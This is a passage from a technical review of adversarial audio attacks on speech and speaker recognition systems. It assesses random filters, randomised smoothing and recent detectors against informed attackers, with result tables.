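| Carlini and Wagner, Lingvo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Hearing-threshold attack, Lingvo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 0% |
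| Attack built for room echoes, Lingvo | 0.88 | 0.97 | 87.1% | 5.7% |
| Informed Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | 0.62 | 0.96 | 94% | 8% |
| Informed Carlini and Wagner, Lingvo | 0.71 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Informed hearing-threshold attack, Lingvo | 0.76 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |

Random filter settings gave no advantage against four of the five attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. They helped against the fifth, which was designed to withstand room echoes and so already tolerated changes to the sound, and against attackers who knew about the defence.

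The false alarm rates are somewhat optimistic because Tao and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each attack, ranging from a word error rate of 0.64 to 0.93. A defender has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack will come. On Lingvo, a threshold of 0.90 gave no false alarms, but catching 87% of the echo-resistant attacks required lowering it to 0.64, which caused false alarms on about one in 18 clean recordings. These tests also used no added background noise.

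For the fixed filter, the informed attack rewrites the recursion as a weighted sum of past inputs. In the paper's worked example, the filter is

y(n) = ⅓x(n) + ⅓x(n−1) + ⅓y(n−2).

Repeatedly substituting the same formula, starting with y(n−2), gives weights of ⅓, ⅓, 1/9, 1/9, 1/27 and so on for successively older samples. Samples beyond the first 21 together contribute less than one step on the 16-bit scale, so the attacker can ignore them. The gradient of this short filter is easy to compute, and attacks using it reduced the fixed filter's AUC to between 0.62 and 0.76.

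The attack on the random filter is less convincing. Tao and colleagues sampled 1,000 random filters and found that each output depended mainly on the latest 20 or so inputs. They again replaced the filter with a short one. They do not say how many random settings the attack averaged over at each step, or how loud its perturbations became. They acknowledge that a better model of the filter and its randomness might defeat the defence.

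They thought exact gradients would take too much computation, because a table linking every output of a ten-second recording to every earlier input would have about ten billion entries. An attacker can avoid that table by applying the chain rule backwards through the filter's steps. The filter uses five multiplications per sample, and the backward calculation takes a similar number, so each pass needs under a million. The calculation would be slow on a graphics card because each step depends on the previous one, but that gives weak protection against an attacker who can work on one recording for a day.

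### Why averaging weakens random defences

Let r stand for the random settings and gᵣ for the filter they produce. An attacker who knows the range of settings but not the next draw can minimise the average loss over R draws:

(1/R) · Σᵣ ℓ_text(f(gᵣ(x + δ)), ŷ).

This method is called expectation over transformation. The gradient for any one draw has a part that all settings share and a part specific to that draw. Averaging over R draws preserves the shared part and reduces the typical size of the draw-specific part by a factor of √R, so 16 draws cut it to a quarter. Using fresh draws at every step reduces it further over the attack. In 2026, Prescott and colleagues treated this averaging, combined with approximate gradients, as a standard baseline for informed attacks.

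A usable defence with random settings must let some features of the sound through under every setting, because the recogniser has to transcribe clean speech. An attacker can alter those features. A random low-pass cut-off, for example, helps little more than a secret one, because the lowest frequencies always pass.

Randomness still makes the attacker's task harder, since a perturbation that has to work for many settings usually needs to be louder. Wider variation in the settings increases the loudness needed, but it also makes clean speech harder to transcribe. Qin and colleagues' attacks, for example, had to work across random rooms, and this made their noise audible.

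An attacker who can retry may not need a high success rate. If a command works on only 10% of random draws and the attacker can play it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 65%. A detector that locks the system after the first failed attempt would prevent retries, but each false alarm would lock out a legitimate user.

### Added noise and voting

The best-documented random defence for speech recognition adds noise instead of filtering. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) adapts randomised smoothing from image classification. The system makes several copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, and combines the recogniser's transcripts by vote.

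Voting on whole transcripts does not work, because 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. Olivier and Raj instead used ROVER, an older program, to align the transcripts of 16 noisy copies and pick the most common word at each position. To limit the loss of accuracy from the noise, they either trained the recogniser briefly on noisy speech or cleaned each noisy copy with a speech-enhancement algorithm.

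The informed attacker averaged gradients over 16 noise draws and treated the enhancement step as if it changed nothing. The table shows results for DeepSpeech 2 on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The last column converts the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) into perturbation energy.

| Defence | Clean: WER against the true text | Attacked: WER against the target | Attacked: SNR | Perturbation energy, no defence = 1 |
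|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0% | 27 dB | 1 |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 3% | 16 dB | 13 |
| σ = 0.01, retrained | 11% | 8% | 14 dB | 20 |
| σ = 0.01, enhancement | 17% | 4% | 10 dB | 50 |
| σ = 0.02, retrained | 14% | 6% | 8 dB | 79 |
| σ = 0.02, enhancement | 31% | 6% | 5 dB | 158 |

The attack came close to the target text against every defence, and the WER against the true text was always 100%. Smoothing forced the attacker to use a much louder perturbation. At the lower noise level, the perturbation needed against the retrained system was only 2 dB louder than against MP3 compression, and the system's clean error was two points higher. The higher noise level gave a larger advantage. The added noise covers every frequency, so the attacker can't move the perturbation into an untouched band, as they could with a low-pass filter.

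Randomised smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, with probability p above one half, the transcript of a noisy copy stays within a chosen word error rate of some sentence. Olivier and Raj prove that this probability remains above one half for every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No choice of attack can break this result, but it covers only very small perturbations. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.013 for the whole recording. Spread evenly over five seconds at 16 kHz, that is about one and a half steps of 16-bit audio per sample, tens of times smaller than typical attacks on undefended recognisers. Establishing p with useful confidence would also take thousands of runs of the recogniser.

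In *Mel frequency spectral domain defenses against adversarial attacks on speech recognition systems* (2023), Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues present a variant that adds the noise to the mel spectrogram and then rebuilds the audio. They call its robustness to strong white-box attacks competitive.

### Random transforms in speaker recognition

The study by Chen and colleagues allows a direct comparison of random and fixed transforms, although for speaker recognition rather than speech recognition. Under strong gradient attacks computed without knowledge of the defence, the system's accuracy was 0% with a low-pass filter and between 74% and 81% with added random noise. The noise also lowered accuracy on clean speech from 99.8% to 89.2%.

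Attackers could also evade the random transforms once they averaged over random draws or aimed for a more confident wrong answer. Attackers without access to gradients had much more trouble. They have to judge each small change to the audio by its effect on the system's output, and random variation obscures that effect. Random settings may therefore be more useful for a commercial service that keeps its model secret than for a system built on a public model.

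One random transform worked well when combined with training on attacked recordings. It groups the frames of acoustic features, starting from randomly chosen frames, and replaces each group with its average. Against a 100-step informed attack that averaged over 50 draws, the combination was 85.5% accurate, compared with 53.8% for training alone. After tuning the attack further, Chen and colleagues put the improvement at 13.62%. A defence can appear much stronger than it is when the attacker averages over draws but doesn't tune the attack's other settings.

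### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

Recent detectors mostly replace the plain filter with a trained model or with several altered versions of the audio. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and Jensen, 2024) used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. Two steps of added noise were enough to stop targeted attacks on Common Voice sentences, and the same model could detect attacks without further training. For speaker recognition, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built FraudWhistler, which generates several variants of a recording and checks for unstable predictions.

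No filter-based attack detector for speech recognition from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published false alarm rates for both clean and noisy speech. However, the low-pass results in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* can be used to estimate how well one simple rule would work, which flags any recording whose transcript is empty before filtering but not after. This rule would have caught 65% of the muting attacks with a 7 kHz cut-off, but only 0.5% with a 7.5 kHz cut-off. Its false alarm rate could not have exceeded 1.5%, because only 1.5% of the unattacked recordings gave an empty transcript before filtering. With mu-law compression, a telephone-era method of coding loudness, in place of the filter, the rule would have caught no attacks, since every attacked transcript stayed empty.

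*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a more systematic way to control false alarms. The detector compares a speaker verification score before and after a purifier tries to remove the perturbation. It sets its threshold from clean recordings alone to meet a chosen false alarm rate, so the threshold, unlike the one in *FIRM*, doesn't depend on which attack the defender expects.

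The same paper also gives a reason to keep the unfiltered path when the attacker knows the defence. An informed attack on one purifier raised the system's equal error rate, the rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, to 53.3%, but the same recordings gave a rate of only 1.2% without the purifier. An attack fitted only to the purified audio thus leaves the scores with and without the purifier far apart, so comparing them should expose it.
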